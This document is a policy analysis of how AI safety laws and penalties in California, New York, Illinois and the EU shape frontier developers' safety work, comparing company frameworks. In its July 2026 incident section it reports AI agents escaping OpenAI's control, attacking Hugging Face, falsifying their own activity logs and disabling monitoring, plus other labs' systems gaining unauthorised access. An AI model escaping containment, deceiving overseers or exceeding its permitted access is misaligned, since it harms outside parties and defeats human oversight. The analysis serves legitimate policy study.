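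The table lists the main enforcers as of December 2026. Its entries for the three state laws follow KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), two comparisons written for companies that have to comply.

| Risk | Rule | Enforcer | What can be penalised | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | EU General Data Protection Regulation | National data protection authorities | Unlawful use of personal data | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
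| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | EU AI Act ban, in force since 2 December 2026 | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | AI systems that make such images | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, the Act's ceiling for banned practices |
| Deception of consumers, including about safety | California's Unfair Competition Law | California Attorney General | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
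| Danger to the public | California's public-nuisance law | California Attorney General | Conduct that endangers the public | No fixed fine; a court can order the company to end the danger |
| Severe risks from general-purpose models | EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Missing documents or inadequate measures against severe risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
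| Catastrophic risk | California's SB 53 | California Attorney General | A missing or broken safety framework, an unreported incident, a false statement | $1 million per violation |
| Catastrophic risk | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York Attorney General | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Catastrophic risk | Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Illinois Attorney General | Much the same, plus a missing audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
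| Foreign access to powerful models | US export controls | US Commerce Department | Exports without a required licence | $1 million per criminal violation, and prison for individuals |
| Release of a dangerous model | US executive order of June 2026 | None, because the scheme is voluntary | Nothing | None |
| Collusion between competitors | California's antitrust law | California Attorney General and district attorneys | Illegal agreements | $1 million per violation |

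Under these ceilings, a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined €1.4 billion over sexual deepfakes, €800 million over personal data and €600 million over severe risks from its models. In California, it would pay at most $1 million each time it broke a promise about catastrophic risk.

The chance of a penalty probably differs in the same direction. Someone who appears in a sexual deepfake can see the harm and complain. A poor test for dangerous capabilities harms no one unless a disaster follows, and few people outside the company would know it was poor. A firm that ranks controls by expected penalty would therefore tend to put controls on deepfakes first.

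OpenAI's response to complaints about child safety fits that pattern. In 2025 a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, then met the company's leaders and said it had sent some of its top people and was working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But the death and the publicity were also good reasons to act, so the episode doesn't show how much the expected penalty mattered. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm to children and deception of adults.

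### What the European Commission can now do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also order a company to take a model off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release.

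Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must guard against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI and violations of basic rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission could therefore penalise a developer for weak safeguards even if the developer had kept all its promises, whereas SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

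The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* treats the requests as a sign of active enforcement. A request is still far from a fine, and companies have little experience to help them estimate their chance of being fined.

Staffing may limit enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even if the unit studied only the twelve companies on METR's list, it would have three people for each. The companies employ far more people who understand their models.

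The Act may also not cover some of the most dangerous work. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption could cover an experimental model even if that model has access to powerful tools inside the company. The exemption's scope matters because a model can escape during testing, before the company has decided to sell it.

The Commission also depends on someone telling it what happened. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July 2026 incident from a company blog post. Gao reports that the Commission has since opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for firms that build on general-purpose models, and for whistleblowers. These channels could help uncover a weak evaluation that caused no visible harm.

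### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out four duties that are most relevant to this question.

- A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors.
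- The company must follow the framework it has published.
- Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- A large developer must send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, and they stay confidential.

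Companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical incident, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. The Attorney General would have to use a more general law to penalise it.

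The law sets no required level of safety. Suppose one company promises 200 hours of dangerous-capability testing for each model and does 150, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does 20. Only the first has clearly broken its framework. If both companies expected enforcement, they would have a reason to promise less. The law weakens that incentive by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

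Catastrophic risk is now partly policed, but California mostly enforces disclosure and companies' own promises. Which safety work is enforced therefore depends partly on what each company writes in its framework. Evaluation for dangerous capabilities is enforced, at least on paper, because every framework must address it. Some containment work is too, because the framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Long-term alignment research is not among the ten topics a framework must cover, so a company could stop doing it without breaking SB 53 unless its framework promised otherwise.

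*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so California lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. The evidence can later inform stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

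Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether developers keep their promises. Enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a serious weakness in a law that relies on those promises, because outsiders can't easily tell when a developer has broken one about an internal test.

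The bill's opponents won changes that weakened it. According to the Committee, earlier drafts allowed penalties of up to $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The legislature also removed protections for contractors who report problems and moved the risk assessments for internal models from public documents to confidential summaries. It narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important in July 2026.

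At the current maximum, the fine alone is unlikely to give a company reason to spend much on safety work. If a company has a 10% chance of paying $1 million for skipping a promised test, its expected penalty is $100,000, which is probably less than a senior AI researcher costs for a year. The company may still do the test to avoid a public accusation that it lied about safety, which could cost it far more than the fine.

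### New York and Illinois

New York's and Illinois's laws define a frontier model the same way California's does, and catastrophic risk almost the same way. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 and shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. New York will run its scheme through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, while Illinois has assigned the job to its emergency-management agency.

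Illinois adds the audits that California dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings and send the state a redacted copy of the report. This addresses the objection that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises. But the auditor will compare the company's conduct with the company's own framework, so a company that made very few promises and kept them could get a clean result.

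The three laws are similar, which reduces the risk that they will crowd out other work. A company can write one framework and train one team to report incidents in all three states. Apart from the Illinois audit, complying with the second and third laws should take little effort compared with the first. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard.

Companies can't be sure how long that standard will last. A presidential order of December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws that the federal government considers excessive, and KPMG says it is unclear whether these three laws will be challenged. A company that expects a court or Congress to overturn them has less reason to build a lasting compliance team.

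### Enforcers with other aims

The most forceful known action against a frontier developer in 2026 used export controls rather than a safety law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the analysis describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice.

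Losing a product for 19 days can cost much more than a fine under SB 53. If the withdrawn models had brought in a hypothetical $10 million a day, the lost sales would have been $190 million. After June, developers had good reason to treat the Commerce Department as their most immediate enforcer, but what safety work that encourages is less clear. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme. A company that doesn't know the criteria for approval can't tell which tests would satisfy them, so it may put its effort into whatever officials ask about.

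Antitrust law could discourage safety work more directly. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Because the plaintiffs are private customers, a court would enforce the law in this case. Private plaintiffs who win a federal antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

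State officials can also enforce antitrust law. California's antitrust law sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation for an illegal agreement, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*. The maximum for breaking a safety framework under SB 53 is the same.

Suppose two developers would each test a model for three more months if the other did the same, but neither wants to wait alone because it would lose customers. They could solve this by agreeing to wait, but an agreement to delay products resembles the kind of deal that antitrust law exists to prevent. If fear of a lawsuit made them drop the extra testing, that would be crowding out in the strict sense, since no agency requires the delay. Sharing test methods or incident warnings carries less legal risk, because it need not restrict what anyone sells.

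The companies' leaders disagree about how much antitrust law hinders joint safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, which suggests the legal risk worried him. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work doesn't have to wait for one. The suit's claims are still allegations, and they do not show that any company has abandoned a joint safety measure.

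### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. SB 53, California's new law, had been in force for more than six months, and the attack was an early test of it because an AI system had escaped its developer's control and harmed another company.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law defines a critical safety incident in four parts, three of which clearly exclude an escape that hurts nobody.

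| What a developer must report | How the July incident compares |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
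| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The fourth part is less clear because METR's outside investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The agents did this during a test of cybersecurity skills, but the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI or the state could still have concluded that the behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law sets no threshold for "materially", and the developer makes the first judgment.

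A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since too many trivial reports could make the important ones hard to find. But the current threshold excludes many near misses that would help the state estimate the danger. Suppose a developer loses control of its agents 100 times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe that year is about 1%. If the office hears only about escapes that hurt someone, it could receive no reports for decades and have no sign of that risk.

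Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an interest in defending the bill. An audit might not have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but the requirement would have given someone outside the company a regular reason to look for problems.

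OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for a stronger SB 53. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

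### What OpenAI did before the lawsuit

The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from investigators to whom it gave access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings in late August. OpenAI gave them records for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

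The investigators could describe what the agents did, but these limits matter for judging neglect, which depends on what the company knew, what a better safeguard would have cost and why nobody installed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for SB 1047, told Mission Local that the report did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

OpenAI says it has also published a detailed technical report, notified the organisations affected, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further incidents. It disclosed the basic facts of the attack almost four months before California sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt that disclosure.

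The cause of the later improvements is harder to establish. Bonta had announced an investigation well before he sued, and members of Congress were demanding records. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, because customers may not want to buy agents from a company that can't contain its own. Fear of enforcement could explain the improvements, but embarrassment or alarm at what had happened could explain them equally well.

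### California's case

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites at its head the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which was written with AI in mind.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. The public-nuisance claim concerns the danger from OpenAI's experiments. According to the complaint, companies and governments should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves.

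California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. California blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

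The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Fortune had counted 19 by mid-October, so the public total was still rising in the weeks before the suit.

If the two figures cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of those events, but the figures may not be comparable. A brief escape that harmed nobody might count as a loss of control in a reply to a subpoena but fall below the company's standard for publication, and one published case might combine several escapes. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the missing cases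 were trivial.

OpenAI said that it takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office, but that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give that objection some support. But if every laboratory has the problem, the whole industry could equally be spending too little on containment.

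*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for every person misled by a safety promise, and a million people were misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue, according to Boone. Those orders could affect the company far more than $400,000 in penalties.

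### Neglect before the attack and enforcement after it

One explanation for the incident is that OpenAI neglected containment because no agency enforced it. Containing test systems is expensive, slows down research and earns no revenue. No inspector checked OpenAI's containment, and SB 53 did not clearly require the company to report an escape that hurt nobody. If it had, OpenAI might have reported the irregular activity in May and fixed the problem two months before the attack. The complaint's account of missed warnings, if true, would fit this explanation well.

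But the gap is only one possible cause. OpenAI was competing with other developers, and its agents may have become more capable than its engineers expected. Some of the harm also fell on an outsider, and a company has less incentive to prevent such harm unless the law makes it pay. To isolate the effect of the gap, a researcher would need to compare OpenAI with a similar developer that had an enforceable duty to contain its tests. Anthropic and Meta don't qualify, because they worked under the same law and had incidents of their own.

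The gap was also narrower than it looked, because the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisances applied to OpenAI throughout. If California wins, containing test systems will have been an enforced control all along, since an authority could penalise a company for failing to do it. The control would have lacked enforcement salience, because before July 2026 few executives can have expected a public-nuisance suit over an AI test.

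That supports the other reading, that a general-purpose enforcer fills gaps after harm. Bonta sued within four months of OpenAI's announcement and did not need a new rule to do so. The suit may also influence companies that are not defendants, as fines did among the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied. Anthropic and Meta may now check their test environments more carefully, even if OpenAI wins.

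Enforcement after harm works best when the harm is noticeable and limited. Hugging Face noticed the attack, survived it and could tell OpenAI. The damages from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people could exceed what the company could pay, and a lawsuit would not help the dead. The general laws therefore do least to deter the disasters that SB 53 was written for, and SB 53's reporting rule may apply only after one has happened.

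Suing a company that has been fairly open can also make other companies less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less about its failures, or investigate them less thoroughly. Compulsory reporting would reduce that problem, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by staying quiet.

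On present evidence, the second reading better describes the law's role, while the first is a plausible but unproven explanation of why OpenAI's containment failed. Under either reading, the case offers little evidence of crowding out. OpenAI faced pressure over child safety before the attack, and Florida had sued it in June over alleged harm to consumers, so executives may have had less time for containment. But the engineers who make a chatbot safer for teenagers are not necessarily the ones who secure a test environment, and nobody has shown that OpenAI moved staff or money from containment to child safety.

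California's lawsuit could provide that evidence, as court disclosures did for Shapira and Zingales's study of DuPont. If the case gets far enough, OpenAI may have to produce budgets, staffing plans and messages from the months before the attack. Those records could show whether managers cut containment work and, if so, why, and whether they mentioned any regulator when deciding.

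## What AI companies' safety documents show

Some of the safety documents that frontier developers publish are required by law, and others are voluntary. If a developer prioritises whatever its nearest enforcer can penalise, three things should follow.

- Its promises will cluster on the risks that a law names.
- Its promises that go beyond the law will shrink once the law applies.
- Its staff and computing time will move towards the duties an agency can enforce.

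Clustering would support the ranking claim, and shrinking promises would be weak evidence of crowding out. If a company moved staff from unenforced safety work to work the law requires, that would be much stronger evidence, because making a promise takes far less effort than doing the work.

### Which risks the companies name

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document to comply with the law and another for their own purposes. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

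OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for California and the EU. It also kept its older voluntary framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind has a single document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

The table compares the main risks in these documents with those in SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, a set of detailed commitments developers can sign to show they meet the AI Act. The entries for Anthropic's compliance framework are based on the company's December 2025 summary.

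| Risk | In SB 53 | In the EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Both documents | Both documents | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Compliance only | Compliance, and a research topic in the voluntary one | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Compliance only | Both documents | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Both documents | Compliance, and a research topic in the voluntary one | Yes |
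| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Neither | Compliance only | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | No | Not as a separate risk | Voluntary only | Voluntary, and part of loss of control in the other | Yes |

The compliance documents follow the law closely. Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons in its voluntary policy, but covers both in the document it wrote for California. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which is almost the same wording as SB 53 uses.

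The last row shows the opposite pattern. All three companies track AI that could automate AI research, although neither SB 53 nor the code lists it as a separate risk, so fear of a penalty can't easily explain why they track it.

It is also hard to tell whether companies based their safety frameworks on the law or lawmakers drew on the frameworks. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state bills stalled, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Frameworks from Meta and xAI, both on METR's list, also suggest that company practice came first. Meta's 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Both companies wrote them before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September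 2025 (date from Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025).

Ease of measurement could also explain some of the clustering. The Decoder reported that OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A legislator choosing a risk to regulate would probably look for similar qualities.

Harmful manipulation offers a better test, because the companies changed their treatment of it. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a main risk in its original framework of December 2023 and dropped it in the April 2025 revision. The EU published its code that July. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September, and OpenAI brought it back in its May 2026 compliance document, though not in its voluntary one.

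Neither company seems to have done much work on manipulation yet. OpenAI sets out three tiers of danger for each of its other risks but none for manipulation, and it says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Both companies call their approach "exploratory". The code may have led them to add manipulation to their documents without yet doing much about it. The code's effect may also have been smaller than the dates suggest, since Google DeepMind (2025) said the addition built on research it had already done.

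### Anthropic's two documents compared

Anthropic says it will use its compliance framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and its voluntary policy to set out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Comparing the summary with the voluntary policy shows which promises Anthropic has kept out of the legal document, or at least thought too minor to mention there.

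| Subject | Compliance framework, as summarised | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A tiered system of evaluations | Evaluations, with thresholds for four capabilities |
| Theft of model weights | Covered | Covered |
| Safety incidents | A plan for responding | A channel for staff to report breaches of the policy |
| Public risk reports | No mention | Every three to six months |
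| Goals for future safety work | No mention | A public roadmap, with updates on progress |
| Outside review of risk reports | No mention | Compulsory in some cases |
| Check that the company followed its own procedures | No mention | By a third party, about once a year |
| Delaying a model | No mention | In two situations that depend on competitors |
| Alignment | Sabotage and loss of control among the risks assessed | Systematic study of the models' behaviour, including their internal workings |

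SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, so the full compliance framework must go further than the summary in at least that respect. Even so, most of the work that resembles the chemical company's fault study appears in the voluntary policy. This work includes the alignment assessments and what Anthropic calls "moonshot" research into ambitious, possibly unconventional ways to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.

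Some of these promises are weaker than they look. Anthropic says its roadmap goals are not hard commitments. The company must get outside review only if a risk report leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped double the pace of AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

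Anthropic's promises to delay a model are narrower still. It will wait for a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but only while it keeps that lead. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model has good safeguards and that its own are worse. Neither promise applies if even one competitor without good safeguards is close behind, although Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

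Other promises have already led to work. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It had also finished an internal study of how different rules on keeping user data could improve its safeguards. The announcement gives no budget or staff numbers, so the size of the projects is unclear.

Anthropic probably limits its legal risk by keeping its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53. The law requires a company to follow that framework, and Anthropic says in a footnote to the voluntary policy that it addresses the law's definitions elsewhere. Missing a roadmap goal is therefore unlikely to violate SB 53 by itself, but lying about one could, because the law bans false statements about catastrophic risk.

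### How promises changed as the laws arrived

Companies made several important cuts to their voluntary promises before the laws took effect. If enforcement caused such cuts, most of them should have come afterward.

| Date | Change | Effect on the company's promises |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops a figure of 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities in tests | Weaker, or more flexible |
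| April 2025 | OpenAI loosens its limits on releasing risky models | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard must stop | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation and expands its treatment of misalignment | Stronger |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its promise to pause alone, and adds risk reports and a roadmap | Mixed |
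| April 2026 | Google DeepMind tracks some risks earlier and raises its security standard | Stronger |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate compliance document | Unclear |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine | |

OpenAI revised its system for evaluating AI risks in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, which makes the revision a useful comparison. The company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. After the change, it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar, Fortune (2025) reported. The revision also added research categories, such as whether a model can hide its abilities or prevent a shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

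Anthropic gave up a stronger promise ten months later. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

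In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticised Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The criticism describes the text fairly. But SB 53 is a poor explanation for the change, since Anthropic had moved its duties under that California law into another document two months before. Long before any state could fine it, the company also had reason to fear embarrassment if it broke a promise to pause.

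By contrast, Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision introduced a security standard that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It also introduced a lower threshold for models that might undermine human control, so that the company would assess them before the danger became severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, calls the update a meaningful improvement but the new governance section thin.

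Some of this strengthening was in areas that a regulator enforces. The EU code calls for signatories to protect their models against both insiders and non-state attackers, so Google DeepMind's new standard is weak evidence that companies go beyond what the law requires. But it is evidence against the idea that when promises are enforceable, companies respond mainly by cutting them.

Competition also influences Google DeepMind's framework. When the company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind can judge that its own release would add little risk. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher argues more generally that companies writing their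 own rules and judging their own performance will weaken those rules as commercial stakes rise. Gallagher cites Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as evidence.

### When a company can be fined for its own promise

How strongly SB 53 encourages companies to promise less depends on what a broken promise would cost them.

Suppose a company plans 200 hours of testing for each model, but knows that a rushed release might force it to stop at 150. It can promise either number. The expected cost of promising 200 is

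chance of falling short × chance that someone finds out × cost of being caught

If the company has a 30% chance of falling short, a 20% chance of being discovered if it does, and a $1 million fine if discovered, its expected fine is $60,000. It will promise 200 hours only if the extra trust this earns from customers, staff or officials is worth more than that.

At first only the promise changes, since the company still plans 200 hours of testing. The testing gets cut when the deadline arrives. With the higher promise, stopping at 150 hours would carry an expected penalty of $200,000 (20% of $1 million), which gives the safety team an argument for more time. The lower promise removes that penalty, so enforcement would have removed a small protection for work beyond the minimum.

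At these values, SB 53's fine gives a frontier developer little reason to promise less, because an expected cost of $60,000 is trivial to it. If being caught would also lose the company $50 million in business through bad publicity, the expected cost of the higher promise rises to about $3 million. Nearly all of that comes from the publicity, which companies already risked before SB 53. The incentive to promise less should be weaker in the EU, where the Commission can also penalise inadequate safeguards.

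A dispute in February 2026 showed that an unclear promise can be of little use. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. A watchdog group claimed that the release broke SB 53, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance".

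OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with more autonomy than the one it released, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). It also called its own framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

The wording had been unclear to at least one outside reader before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, concluded that high cyber ability "probably" required safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a model widely inside the company. That makes OpenAI's defence more believable, but it also means the company benefited from writing an unclear rule.

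California does not appear to have announced any action over the release. The Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit concerns a different incident and relies on older laws. If companies conclude that ambiguous promises are legally safe, they have less reason to write clear ones.

Three months after the complaint, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The company designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". It commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures that keep risks acceptable, but contains no rule linking high cyber ability to safeguards against misalignment. The section on outside experts has three sentences, each describing something OpenAI "may" do. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the framework.

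This is the clearest sign of a company promising less where a regulator could enforce the promise. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had another reason to write the document, because it needed a public summary of its safety measures for the EU code. Anthropic had separated its own documents before anyone complained about OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) also says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond current legal requirements. The company may have kept all of its more ambitious promises but moved them to where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine.

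Using separate documents could even help companies stay ambitious, because they can publish a difficult goal without their lawyers worrying about a penalty for missing it. GovAI's researchers think the separation was unnecessary. Google DeepMind kept a single document and strengthened it after SB 53 took effect, which gives their view some support.

Anthropic has also asked for more enforcement, which a company trying only to limit its legal risk would be unlikely to do. In June 2026, it proposed that frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them (Anthropic 2026). The proposal is consistent with the company's complaint about competition, since such a law would also bind its rivals.

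California has not yet decided how much detail a framework should contain, according to *Trust but Verify*. If the state asks for specific tests and numbers, companies will gain less from vague language, though they could still choose modest numbers.

### Staff and computing time

The documents cannot show whether companies moved staff or computing time towards enforced duties. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks compared here contain no figures for how much of either each safety task receives. Anthropic makes one official responsible for ensuring that its voluntary policy has "sufficient resources", but does not define "sufficient".

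Earlier promises were more precise. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power. SB 53 did not exist yet, so its enforced duties cannot have displaced the work. The episode also shows why a public pledge is poor evidence of the resources a team receives.

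Anthropic dropped its 1% figure for testing in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. It replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker might make. That could require more or less than 1%, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

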